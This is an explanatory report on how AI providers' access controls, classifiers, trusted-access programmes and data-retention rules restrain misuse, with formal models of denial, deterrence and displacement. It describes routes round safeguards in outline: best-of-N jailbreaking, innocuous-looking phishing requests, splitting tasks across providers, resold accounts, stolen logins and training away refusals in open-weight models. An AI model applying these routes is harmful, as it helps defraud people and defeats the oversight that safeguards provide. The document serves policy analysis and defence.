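# Reliance on AI providers' access controls to restrain misuse

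## Upstream providers, downstream users and what restraint means

Access controls on an artificial intelligence (AI) model are the rules and mechanisms that determine who may use which of its capabilities. A company that runs a large language model, software that writes text and computer code on request, may verify customers' identities, keep its strongest version for selected partners, limit how many requests an account can send, or close accounts that break its terms. Other safeguards include training models to refuse certain requests, filtering what users type and what the model returns, and monitoring use, by software or by staff, to find abuse. All of these measures target misuse, which *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) defines as the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes, a definition that excludes accidents and incompetence.

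Anyone who relies on access controls to limit fraud, hacking or weapons work assumes that the controls stop some people who would otherwise have used the model for harm. This is hard to check, because the provider seldom sees what people do after it turns them away.

### Who can see and stop a request

People often reach a model through several companies. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) explains that end users may get access directly from the developer or through other firms' products, and one firm can fill several of these roles. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) gives the example of a customer-service chatbot, where one organisation supplies the model, another hosts it, and a third adds its own guardrails and company knowledge.

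A small software firm might sell a tool for drafting sales emails that uses Claude Fable 5.1, a model from the developer Anthropic. The firm rents the model through Amazon Bedrock, where Amazon Web Services (AWS) hosts other companies' models. When a user types a request, the firm's code adds instructions and sends everything to AWS, which runs the model and returns the text. Anthropic and AWS are the upstream providers in this chain, and the software firm and its user are the downstream actors.

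The firm knows the user's account and can close it. AWS sees the traffic that arrives under the firm's account. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, in the October 2026 version for its European cloud, AWS keeps all traffic to this model for up to 30 days and searches it automatically for abuse. AWS staff may read what the classifiers (programs that sort text into harmless and suspect) have flagged, and AWS can suspend a customer who breaks the terms or ignores its questions. It does not share the retained traffic with model developers. AWS had explained in April that it keeps developers out by copying their software into accounts they cannot enter. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, as of November 2026, Anthropic still applies its real-time classifiers and enforcement systems to all traffic on every platform. Its safeguards can therefore act on a request that nobody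 at Anthropic can read afterwards.

Who checks a model's logs can depend on the host. Google Cloud's abuse monitoring documentation also sets a 30-day limit for the models it designates "Advanced AI", but on Google Cloud both Google and the model's developer run automated tools over the logs. A customer who wants Claude Fable 5 must agree to share the data with Anthropic. The rules also change quickly. In June 2026 AWS still described abuse detection on Bedrock as fully automated, with no storage of requests and no human review.

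Upstream companies mostly can't see individual end users. OpenAI asks application makers to attach a stable, scrambled identifier for each user, so that it can block one person without blocking the rest of the organisation. It recommends the identifier but doesn't require it, and it relies on the application to stop a blocked user from opening a new account. OpenRouter, a reseller that passes requests on to many developers' models, warns its customers that requests without identifiers all share one identity upstream, so a block triggered by one user can affect everyone on the account.

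Some large customers will soon hold the logs themselves. In September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that its automated systems would analyse traffic stored in the customer's own cloud and send any warnings to the customer's staff, without requiring review by Anthropic employees. This suits a bank worried about a rogue employee or a stolen password, but it offers much less protection if the customer itself is misusing the model.

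### Structured access

The theory behind these arrangements comes largely from *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022). A trained model is a file that people can inspect, copy and pass on. On a suitable computer, it is also a tool that people can use to write an essay or sort social media posts. Structured access lets people use the tool through a controlled interface without receiving the file.

Shevlane's case for access controls starts with why publishing only some of the information fails. Knowledge of how to do something has good and bad uses, and he finds no amount of it that would allow only the good ones. Microsoft researchers ran into this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot they feared would produce offensive output. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text, so users could either generate nothing or find substitute code online and use the model in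 full.

A developer that keeps the model file can impose what Shevlane calls use controls. Some are built into the software, such as an output filter or a deliberate gap in the training data. Others are procedural and govern how people gain and keep access. A developer that does not want its model to diagnose illness could remove medical text from the training data, or vet applicants and reject those who plan to use it for diagnosis. Procedural controls can draw finer distinctions. OpenAI classed proposed applications of GPT-3, an early language model, as generally safe, forbidden or to be judged case by case. A chatbot confined to mathematics would probably pass and an open-ended one would not, and OpenAI could in theory monitor requests for signs that an application had drifted from what its maker promised. Today's trusted-access programmes, which give vetted users capabilities withheld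 from the public, are also procedural controls.

Use controls work only if users cannot alter the model or build another one without the controls, so Shevlane adds a class of controls on modification and reproduction. The simplest is to keep the model file and training code secret. Someone who has the file can retrain the model until it stops refusing, and someone with the training code and data can repeat the training without the safety measures. Vetting recipients fails as well, because a trustworthy recipient can pass a copy to an untrustworthy one. Anderljung and Hazell give examples of how little effort such changes can take. In early versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download, users could switch off the safety filter by deleting a few lines of code. In 2021, two researchers reversed the toxicity penalty in a drug-discovery program and, within hours,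 generated a list of more than 40,000 toxins on a 2015 laptop.

Hosting the model in the cloud blocks most of these routes and lets the developer withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous, which nobody can do once the model file is in circulation. One route, distillation, stays partly open because a user can collect the model's answers and train a new model on them. Shevlane proposes capping the number of queries to limit this. He reasons about what a provider could control but does not measure how people behave once the controls are in place.

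### The counterfactual question

Access controls restrain an actor when the actor does not pursue a dangerous use that they would have pursued without the controls. Restraint therefore depends on how the same actor would behave over the same period with the controls and without them. Only one of those situations ever occurs, and a provider's logs cover only the part of it that takes place on the provider's own service.

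"Absent" is also ambiguous, since it could mean that one company drops its controls while its competitors keep theirs, or that every company drops them at once. The change in misuse would measure that company's contribution in the first case and the effect of the whole system in the second. The two can differ widely, because a single provider's refusals may do little more than send people to its rivals, while refusals common to all providers leave people fewer places to go.

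### Five explanations for a clean record

Suppose a would-be phisher signs up for the email-drafting tool. He wants to trick named employees into giving up their passwords, using a message tailored to each one. A year later, neither the software firm nor AWS nor Anthropic has any record of phishing on his account.

Denial is one explanation, and it doesn't require fear. He tries, gets refusals or useless text, and drops the scheme because he decides the controls have made success too unlikely or more trouble than the passwords are worth.

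A phisher is deterred when he believes he could get the messages but gives up because he expects detection and punishment. The firm has his card number, AWS has a month of his requests, and the police might ask for both. Strategic studies uses the word "deterrence" more broadly. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, describes punishment and denial as its two historical forms. The narrower sense is more useful for access controls, because denial depends on what the safeguards can do, while deterrence depends on what the phisher believes about them. Strengthening one can weaken the other. Anderljung and Hazell observe that measures for spotting misuse often work best when few people know the details, or even that the measures exist. Secret monitoring may therefore catch phishers, but it will not deter them.

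In displacement, a phisher who is refused a few times moves to another company's model or writes the messages by hand. The provider's record looks the same as it would under denial, but the victims still get the emails. Which outcome occurs depends on the phisher's outside option, meaning his best way of reaching the same end without this provider. Denial easily turns into displacement. Swan's *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity* illustrates deterrence by denial with an owner who secures a car, and adds that thieves then become more likely to turn to easier targets.

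One documented switch of this kind involved people with legitimate aims. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into parts of its systems. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recounts that the company's staff first took the evidence to commercial models, which refused because the material contained real attack commands. The staff finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, a model they ran on their own machines. Skilled people with suitable hardware can evidently switch during an emergency, but the episode doesn't indicate how many criminals do.

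Criminologists have studied displacement for decades and usually find less of it than sceptics expect. In *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion*, a police guide available from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, Guerette cites a 1993 review in which 91 percent of 33 studies found little or no displacement. In a second review, of 55 studies, 40 percent found none, and six of those found that the benefits of prevention spread further than intended. These results should be applied to AI with caution, because a burglar who moves to another district has to learn new streets, whereas a phisher may need only a new account. Guerette also warns of "malign" displacement, in which the move makes matters worse. A phisher who leaves a monitored service for an unmonitored one would be an example.

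Access controls may not be the reason a user refrains from misuse. Most people who sign up for a tool that drafts sales emails want to sell something. Others may like the idea of phishing but lack the other resources it requires. Anderljung and Hazell stress that misuse usually combines AI with other capabilities, and a phisher without a list of targets or a way to turn passwords into money will gain little from well-written emails. Counting such people as restrained would overstate the effect of the controls.

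Undetected misuse also produces a clean record. As Anderljung and Hazell point out, phishing messages look much like marketing emails, so a phisher may get what he asks for without being detected. He may also spread the work over several accounts, or use a stolen login so that his requests appear under a respectable company's name. Anthropic reports that it has seen both patterns, and gives them as reasons for storing traffic instead of checking each request once and discarding it. Microsoft lets some customers of its own hosting service opt out of human review, but concedes that this may make detection less accurate.

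In both denial and deterrence, the phisher gives up. In displacement he goes elsewhere, and in undetected misuse he gets past the controls without being noticed. Real cases can combine these outcomes. For example, he might settle for a weaker model and send half as many emails, which would partly restrain him and give his targets some relief.

### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' parameters, the numbers that training produces, for anyone to download, run and modify. The developer of such an open-weight model has no account to close and no traffic to inspect. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) notes that access rules cannot apply to these models and that developers cannot constrain their inputs or outputs. Developers can still train an open-weight model to refuse requests, but users can train the refusals away. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026)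 says many users will lack the skill or motive to do this, and identifies highly motivated malicious actors as the concern. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, add that nobody can recall a published model, and that those responsible for managing the risk lose sight of who is using it and for what. For a phisher refused by every hosted service, an open-weight model may be the best outside option left. Its usefulness depends partly on the capability lag, the time open-weight models take to match closed ones.

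### What each kind of evidence can show

Kembery and colleagues complained in 2024 that work on access decisions relied largely on theoretical risks and benefits, with little data. More evidence has since become available, but each kind addresses a different part of the question.

Providers' documents establish which controls exist, whom they cover and who can read the logs. At best, they show that a provider could stop misuse. They are also a poor guide to how companies choose their controls. Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, judged those choices often ad hoc and opaque. Companies' record of keeping their commitments is evidence of whether controls that restrain people this year will still be there next year.

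Researchers can use formal models of an actor's decision to derive the conditions under which a rational phisher would give up, move on or persist, but not to estimate how many real phishers meet those conditions. Experiments come closest to the counterfactual, because researchers can assign some people an AI model with safeguards and others one without, then compare the results. Experiments are better suited to studying denial than deterrence, since volunteers in an approved study have little reason to fear the police.

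Researchers can learn where misusers go after a refusal by observing criminal forums or reading providers' reports on the accounts they have closed, but these sources over-represent people who talk and people who get caught. A well-documented case proves that a control can fail or that a misuser can switch to an alternative, but not how often either happens. Tests of open-weight models measure how good the alternative to hosted services is. They don't show whether the people those services turn away have the skill, hardware or patience to use it.

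## How providers screen and watch their users

Providers can stop a harmful request at several points between sign-up and account closure. Anthropic and OpenAI describe these checks in help pages and announcements, in enough detail to follow a request through their systems and see what each check depends on.

### From sign-up to a closed account

If the would-be phisher skips the email-drafting tool and opens his own account with Anthropic, he may be able to send his first request without showing any document. Anthropic checks identity only for a few uses, such as when someone tries to access certain capabilities or during routine checks of the platform. The user must then show Anthropic's contractor, Persona, a physical government photo ID that he has with him, and may also have to take a live selfie. According to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*, that company also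 asks users for a government ID only occasionally, and it makes no exceptions for those it asks.

The model makes the next check. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains that the company's safeguards and training teams work together to teach Claude to decline illegal activity and recognise attempts to write malicious code or fraudulent content. Claude should refuse if the phisher announces that he wants to trick a bank's employees, but it has much less evidence of his intent if he just asks for a friendly message from the IT department about a password reset.

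Classifiers read the conversation as it happens. Anthropic's classifiers are themselves Claude models, each instructed or specially trained to spot one type of violation, and several can run at once. When a classifier detects that a user may be producing spam or malware, the system can add instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that guides the model's answers, which Anthropic calls response steering. In a narrow set of cases, the system stops the model from answering at all. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reported at the launch of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public in June 2026, that the model also passes some risky questions about hacking and biology to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8.

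Steering and rerouting are forms of denial, since a phisher gets a worse email than he wanted. They may do little to deter him if he doesn't notice them. They also have to use little computing power and leave innocent users alone, which Anthropic describes as a considerable challenge because its classifiers process trillions of tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write.

Some misuse is visible only across several exchanges. One polite email to a bank employee looks like office correspondence, but 40 of them to named staff at the same bank look like a campaign. Anthropic looks for such patterns with a method it calls hierarchical summarisation, in which software summarises each interaction and then analyses the summaries together for signs of misuse across the account. The company uses this method to monitor possible hacking and the feature that lets Claude operate a computer.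 Its investigators also look for unusual spikes in account activity, compare their findings with industry reports and public code, and watch hacker forums.

Repeated attempts to get round the safeguards also form a pattern across prompts. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of "best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which a user sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that the model will answer one. A classifier that judges each prompt separately has hundreds of chances to make a mistake, but a system that stores the prompts can recognise the series even if one variation succeeded.

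Human reviewers enter the process late. By default, Anthropic's staff cannot read stored conversations with the models it lists as covered, which are the Mythos and Fable models. A small group of approved reviewers can open one of these conversations through a controlled route, for example after an automated flag, and the system records each access in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. The system deletes each conversation after 30 days unless it has flagged the conversation or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs can hold prompts, responses and classifier results. OpenAI also keeps these logs for up to 30 days by default, or longer where the law requires it or someone needs protection from harm.

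Anthropic may then warn the user or, in severe cases, terminate the account, and it has separate defences against people who open new accounts fraudulently. The next steps are less clear. The law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material, and OpenAI keeps images flagged as such for manual review even for customers whose other data it never stores. For other misuse, Anthropic's 2025 description mentions public threat reports, which other companies can read, but no procedure for referring a user to the police. A phisher who read the description would learn that he might lose his account, but nothing in it would make him expect arrest, which deterrence in the narrow sense requires.

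### Trusted access at OpenAI

Trained refusals and classifiers both rely on the text of a request, which in computer security often doesn't reveal the user's purpose. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code". Both a programmer trying to fix the code and an intruder looking for a way in would type that. Depending on how strict it is, a filter will either block both or help both. OpenAI responded by taking the user's identity into account.

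OpenAI launched the programme in February 2026 alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Individuals could verify their identity through an automated process in which, according to Willison (2026), Persona checks a photo of a government ID. Verified users met fewer refusals on security work. Research teams that wanted a more permissive model could express interest in a separate, invitation-only scheme. Members were still banned from stealing data, creating malware or testing systems without permission.

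In April OpenAI added tiers above the basic one and said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. According to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), customers who did more to prove they were defenders could ask for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses less. This model could also take apart compiled software, the machine-readable form of most programs, and look for malware or weaknesses without the source code. OpenAI started with vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. It also gave the model to two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, to evaluate its abilities and safeguards.

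OpenAI defended the breadth of the programme by saying that a company should not decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. It wanted objective criteria that software could increasingly apply. This approach admits many more honest users than hand-picking would, but an impostor has to satisfy a published procedure instead of a sceptical person.

The programme is now called Daybreak. In August OpenAI split it into Daybreak Blue, for most defenders, and Daybreak Red, for those who develop working attacks in authorised research. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) measures what each tier unlocked. OpenAI's staff assembled requests for advanced attack techniques, such as bypassing a login or gaining an administrator's powers, and counted how often each model complied. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general-purpose model, completed 1.5 percent of them with its normal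 safeguards. With Blue access, which removed the filters around the model, it completed 2.0 percent. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only Red members could use, completed 95.0 percent.

For these requests the filters made almost no difference, because the model's own training led it to refuse anyway. Blue members benefit on less extreme work, such as analysing malware or responding to a break-in, where the filters would otherwise interfere. The jump to 95 percent means that hardly any technical barrier to these requests remains once someone has Red access. OpenAI then depends on having admitted the right people and on noticing when one of them misbehaves. The test was internal and measured whether the model complied, so it does not show how useful the answers would have been to a criminal.

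OpenAI was more cautious with GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 flagship. Fortune (2026) reported that the model's cyber functions would go first to a small group of organisations, which OpenAI declined to name, and then to more users through Daybreak Blue once the company was confident of "the right calibration". Access has so far widened only partly, and according to OpenAI's current rules, Blue members get Astra with standard safeguards unless their workspace also has Red approval. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra requires Red without exception. Individuals can apply only for Blue, although a few have Red as an exception. GPT-6 Cyber requires a separate approval on top of Red, and organisations can reach it through OpenAI's programming interface only from internet addresses on an approved list.

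### Trusted access at Anthropic

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, through which it gave a model called Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. Anthropic considered the model too good at finding and exploiting security flaws to release widely. Apple and Microsoft were among the partners, according to Built In's *What Is Claude Mythos and Why Is Anthropic Restricting Access?*. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) put the number of partners at about 40 organisations, at a time when OpenAI was preparing to admit thousands of people. Organisations lobbied to join over the next two months, and in June Anthropic added about 150 in more than fifteen countries.

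That month Anthropic also split its strongest model into two products. Mythos 5 went to the vetted partners, with an interruption after a US government directive, and Fable 5 went to the public. The two share an underlying model, as do their successors, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, but Fable has additional safeguards for hacking and biology. The restricted and public products therefore differ largely in their access controls. Anyone who defeats Fable's safeguards or gets into a Mythos account has access to the same abilities.

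New members now go through a formal application process instead of being invited. The Cyber Verification Program originally covered Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models, with a single level of access. In October 2026 the company divided the program into three tiers and added Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* confirms that security teams can now apply for the newest model. Biologists have a parallel scheme, the Life Sciences Verification Program. Glasswing's members keep their access and move to the highest cyber tier without a new review for current models.

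The table sets out the tiers as Anthropic and OpenAI described them in late 2026.

| Tier | Who can apply | What applicants provide | What they gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Proof of identity, a description of their work, a declaration about account security | Malware analysis, incident response, checking of suspected vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | The above, plus evidence of professional security testing and stricter security controls | Authorised break-in tests and development of attack tools |
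| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Evidence of authority to test critical systems; review in collaboration with the US government | Attack testing of power grids, flight systems and bank transfer networks |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults, organisations and governments | Identity or organisation details and intended use | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and several other general models |
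| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Businesses, with a few individual exceptions | Details of the organisation, its security capabilities and intended work | Fewer refusals on Astra models, and access to GPT-5.6 Cyber |

### What an applicant has to prove

Anthropic demands much more evidence for its second tier of access than for its first. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), an individual applying for Defense Access must provide a photo ID, possibly a selfie, and an account of their security work, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. A firm that wants Red Team Access for professional break-in testing needs evidence that outsiders can confirm, such as an accreditation, membership of an international association of incident-response teams, or recent credit in the public vulnerability register for a discovery. A small firm with none of these can instead show a business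 registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent client reference or redacted report. Anthropic warns that it usually won't accept a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot.

These requirements would stop most casual impostors, and a patient one would have to maintain a plausible company for a year. They establish who the applicants are and what they have done before, but the provider has to rely on promises about future conduct. A qualified tester who decides to break into a bank could therefore still meet the requirements. Applicants also vouch for their own security controls, such as strong login protection and, for the higher tiers, background checks on staff.

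Verification may still deter such a person, because once the provider has his face, his legal name and his employer's registration number, a flag on his account can be traced to someone the authorities could find. The phisher on an ordinary account has much less to fear. Trusted access could therefore deter its members more than general monitoring deters the public, but only if members believe the provider would notice misuse and report it to the authorities.

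Anthropic's criteria also cover risks unrelated to the applicant's honesty, such as what its government or customers might do with what they get from it. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), from October, lists reasons an organisation might be turned down, including that its government could compel it to hand over access, or that its customers are mainly military, intelligence or police bodies, which might repurpose what they receive.

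Screening continues after approval. Anthropic forbids extortion, election interference, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious purpose at every tier, and it can narrow or withdraw access if it sees a violation. OpenAI keeps the extra permissions off until an administrator enables them for particular people or projects. Since September 2026 it has also required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts. These are small physical devices needed to log in, so a thief who has only the password cannot use the account.

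### Where monitoring goes blind

Under zero data retention, the provider does not store a customer's prompts or the model's answers. Banks, hospitals and law firms want this arrangement because they handle other people's confidential information. Real-time checks still run, but the provider has no stored record for connecting one request with another. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the company's existing safety systems for these customers assessed each interaction separately, so they could miss repeated probing of safeguards or coordination between accounts.

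Anthropic and OpenAI responded differently at first. Anthropic made 30-day storage a condition of using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including for customers who previously had zero retention. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this with OpenAI's plan to keep zero retention and add a technique it calls Private Safety Processing. Content stays on the customer's infrastructure or is stored in encrypted form on OpenAI's, with the customer holding the keys. Automated systems examine related interactions together. If they find a risk, OpenAI learns its category and severity, while the customer receives the full alert.

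Within weeks Anthropic announced a similar design, the Enterprise Frontier Safeguards described in the previous section. OpenAI's version is better suited to cases where the customer is the misuser, because OpenAI also gets a signal it can use to decide on enforcement. But OpenAI would have to act on a category and a severity score, and only the suspected customer could show what really happened.

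Until Anthropic's system is ready, an exemption leaves a gap in its rules. Eligible customers can use the Fable models for internal business without having their requests stored (zero retention), though Anthropic keeps the right to withdraw this in response to misuse. The exemption also covers internal work under the Cyber Verification Program, so some of the customers with the fewest technical restrictions are also among those whose past requests nobody at Anthropic can examine. Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, an earlier application form, excluded organisations with zero retention altogether. The exempt customers are established businesses that Anthropic has chosen, which lowers the risk of a fraudulent applicant but does little about a dishonest employee or a stolen login.

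OpenAI can also suspend the arrangement for a specific customer and model. If it thinks this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe harm, it may store the content its classifiers flag and have staff read it. The terms require it to notify the customer in writing first. This notice can help an honest company look for a compromised account, but it also alerts a dishonest one, which can then stop or move elsewhere.

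Sales through cloud companies put another firm between the provider and the user. OpenAI said in April that it might limit access to its permissive cyber models on such platforms, because it may know less there about the user, the setting and the purpose of a request. Anthropic tries to partly address this by requiring cloud customers to link their accounts to its own verification portal and run a command that proves they administer those accounts. Its cyber programme normally requires human review of automated flags, but according to Anthropic, Amazon Bedrock does not yet support such review. This seems to conflict with AWS's statement that its own staff may read flagged traffic, unless Anthropic means review by Anthropic staff. For now, the programme on Bedrock is open only to customers with an exemption from data retention, whose traffic Anthropic has agreed not to review in the usual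 way.

A shared or resold account defeats the identity check more simply, because someone other than the verified applicant is using it. OpenAI forbids Daybreak members to resell access or pass other people's requests through it. Anthropic caps the number of users in its upper tiers and limits Red Team Access to members of the team named in the application, although administrators can add those members later without a new application. On Anthropic's Team plans, the extra permissions reach every user in the organisation. These rules don't reveal a resold account on their own, so the provider has to infer the sale from behaviour, such as a sudden rise in activity.

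Splitting a task between providers leaves each of them even less to see. The phisher could have one company's model summarise what a bank's employees post online, ask a second company's model for a password-reset notice in corporate style, and get a third to build the web page that collects the answers. Each company's log would hold one ordinary request. Anthropic stores traffic only from its own models and deletes unflagged traffic after 30 days. Its investigators also search outside reports and hacker forums, which may reveal the rest of the scheme, though probably after the emails have gone out.

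### Who answers for an application's users

Most of these blind spots matter more when the customer is a software company with its own users. The company knows its users and what its product is for, while the provider sees the traffic and has better classifiers. Catching a phisher may require combining what the two have.

Contracts can make customers responsible for monitoring their users, but they do not ensure that the monitoring happens. OpenAI makes customers with zero data retention, or with a related option that keeps content out of its abuse logs, responsible for their users' compliance with its policies. These customers must also meet any legal duty to moderate or report content. The application developer is therefore responsible in the cases where OpenAI has given up its own record. This is reasonable for a bank with a compliance department, but a two-person start-up that sells email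 software may have nobody to do the work and may assume that OpenAI's classifiers are enough.

A developer has some reason to make that assumption, because the provider advertises its safeguards, while the developer must pay for any additional check and loses the customers it turns away. The provider can make the opposite assumption, since the contract makes the developer responsible for its own users. If each relies on the other, a request that both companies prohibit can get through without either having checked the person who sent it. The identifiers that OpenAI recommends for each end user would help to connect what each company can see, but developers who are content to rely on the provider can leave them out.

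For their most dangerous capabilities, the two providers no longer rely on a general promise. OpenAI bars Daybreak from customer-facing products and sends companies that want to build such products to a partner programme, where it reviews the proposal and its engineers help build the product, including the safeguards and controls. OpenAI cannot do this for every small developer that rents a model, so the method suits a few products with unusual powers.

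Anthropic's rules depend on how much control the end customer has over the model. Approval for internal use doesn't allow a member to serve clients. A security firm needs a separate approval for each service, and a company officer has to sign off on it. In what Anthropic calls a managed service, the firm's staff operate Claude and deliver a finished report or repaired code, so the client never types a prompt or sees raw output. In a constrained product, the client uses a tool built on Claude but cannot direct the model. In an unconstrained product, the client could write prompts, which would give someone unverified much of the verified member's access.

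In October Anthropic accepted applications only for managed services. It has since begun accepting applications for constrained products for defensive work, if they store their data, but it still doesn't accept unconstrained products. Developers who serve clients without approval can be removed from the programme. These rules go further than a clause about users' compliance because they limit what a careless developer could pass on.

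They also cover only a small part of the market. The email-drafting firm from the previous section needs no special cyber access, so nobody at Anthropic reviews its product under this programme. Its users write their own requests, and the firm decides whether to check them. The providers' terms establish whom the providers can hold responsible after abuse occurs, but don't show how many developers look for it beforehand.

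### Rules on paper and behaviour

The same limit applies to the providers' own controls. A published rule is good evidence of what a company intends to do, and a detailed one, such as a seat limit that cuts off every workspace when an organisation exceeds it, is probably part of working software. OpenAI's completion rates measure what a tier unlocks, but only on a set of test requests that OpenAI's own staff wrote.

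Learning what the controls prevent requires knowing what happened to the people they stopped. Anthropic publishes its target times for deciding on applications, but its programme page does not give the share it rejects or how many rejected applicants appeared to want the model for crime. According to the page, unsuccessful applicants can keep using the generally available models and can apply again after seven days. Honest researchers and criminals alike might use that week to strengthen their applications, whether with a better reference or a better false identity.

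## Models of when controls change behaviour

Controls change a misuser's behaviour only if they make his scheme less attractive than his alternatives, which include dropping it. Economists have long modelled crime this way. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated offending as a choice people make when the expected payoff, after allowing for the chance of punishment, exceeds what they could get otherwise. The same approach gives conditions under which the phisher would give up, move elsewhere or persist.

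### The phisher's calculation

Suppose the phisher values his scheme at

pV − dS − c

where p is the chance of success, V is what success is worth to him, d is the chance of detection, S is what the resulting sanction would cost him, and c is the cost of trying, in money, time and effort. He uses the provider's model if the total is positive and larger than the total for his outside option.

Trained refusals and filters lower p. Identity checks raise c, because the misuser has to find a document that will pass, and they can raise S by attaching a real name to the account. Monitoring raises d. Bans and reports to the police determine S. Denial therefore works through p and c, while deterrence works through d and S. Zero data retention can lower d while leaving p almost unchanged, because the real-time filters keep running.

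His decision depends on what he believes each of the five terms to be. The true value of p also matters, because it determines how many bank employees lose their passwords if he goes ahead.

The numbers in the following example are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. Without controls, p is 0.3, V is 100 and c is 5. Filters cut p to 0.1. Monitoring adds a 0.5 chance that he loses 20 to a sanction. In the last two rows, he has an unmonitored open-weight model with c at 4, and p is first 0.06 and then 0.2.

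| Case | Value of using the provider | Value of the open-weight model | What he does | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 30 − 5 = 25 | None available | Uses the provider | 30% |
| Filters only | 10 − 5 = 5 | None available | Uses the provider | 10% |
| Monitoring only | 30 − 10 − 5 = 15 | None available | Uses the provider | 30% |
| Filters and monitoring | 10 − 10 − 5 = −5 | None available | Gives up | 0% |
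| Both, with a weak alternative | −5 | 6 − 4 = 2 | Moves | 6% |
| Both, with a better alternative | −5 | 20 − 4 = 16 | Moves | 20% |

This phisher gives up only when filters and monitoring are combined, so a researcher who tested each control separately would find that neither stopped him.

With the weak alternative, he still goes ahead, but his chance of success falls from 30 to 6 percent, an 80 percent reduction. Counting only the people who give up would miss this benefit, and an estimate based on the provider's own logs would overstate it.

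Most of the benefit disappears if the alternative improves. With p at 0.2, the reduction is only 33 percent, although the provider's controls are the same. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones and said the gap had shortened. A provider's controls may therefore greatly reduce harm from any fixed task, but only for a limited time.

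The 80 percent figure is also based on a single attempt. When the phisher runs a model on his own computer, no provider can close his account, so he can keep trying, and each new attempt is still worth 2 to him. If the attempts are independent, six of them give him a 31 percent chance of at least one success, slightly higher than his chance from one attempt with the uncontrolled model.

Monitoring can even increase the harm. Suppose the provider has only filters, so its model is worth 5 to the phisher, and his alternative is effective but expensive, with p at 0.12 and c at 9, which makes it worth 3. He stays with the provider and succeeds 10 percent of the time. If the provider adds monitoring, the phisher switches to the alternative and succeeds 12 percent of the time. This is a case of what Guerette calls malign displacement, and it can happen when people were avoiding the alternative because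 of its cost rather than because of poor quality.

Outside options also take time to acquire, and some people get them sooner than others. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* assumes that each group finds an adequate substitute for a withheld model at its own constant average rate, λ, so its chance of having one by time t is 1 − e^(−λt). Theft, distillation, resold access and a rival's release each have their own rate, and these rates add up to λ, so closing one route reduces λ only by that route's rate.

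The paper's baseline rates are assumed rather than measured. They imply that sophisticated adversaries would wait an average of about 1.05 years for a substitute, and ordinary defenders 1.43 years. After one year, 61 percent of the adversaries and 50 percent of the defenders would have a substitute, so withholding the model would still hold back a larger share of defenders than of adversaries. Opportunists hardly look for substitutes, so withholding the model holds back nearly all of them.

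### Ten providers and one phisher

Rival hosted models are outside options too. Suppose ten providers each independently block 95 percent of harmful attempts, and the phisher tries once with each. The chance that all ten block him is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 0.60, so he gets through at least once about 40 percent of the time, even though each provider could accurately claim to block 95 percent of attempts.

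This calculation treats the providers' failures as independent, but the result depends heavily on how much those failures overlap. If all ten providers failed on exactly the same requests, a phisher refused by one would be refused by the rest, and he would get through 5 percent of the time. If no two providers failed on the same request, he would get through 50 percent of the time.

Different companies' models are likely to share some vulnerabilities to jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) compared 20 open-weight models on a fixed set of jailbreaks. Models that process text in similar ways internally tended to be vulnerable to the same jailbreaks, with no exceptions among highly similar pairs. The models came from only three families, so the result may not carry over to ten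 competing companies.

Models from different companies can make similar errors, at least in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. It suggests overlapping training data as one cause. Forecasting is very different from refusing to help a phisher, so this supports the idea that models share weaknesses in their refusals only by analogy.

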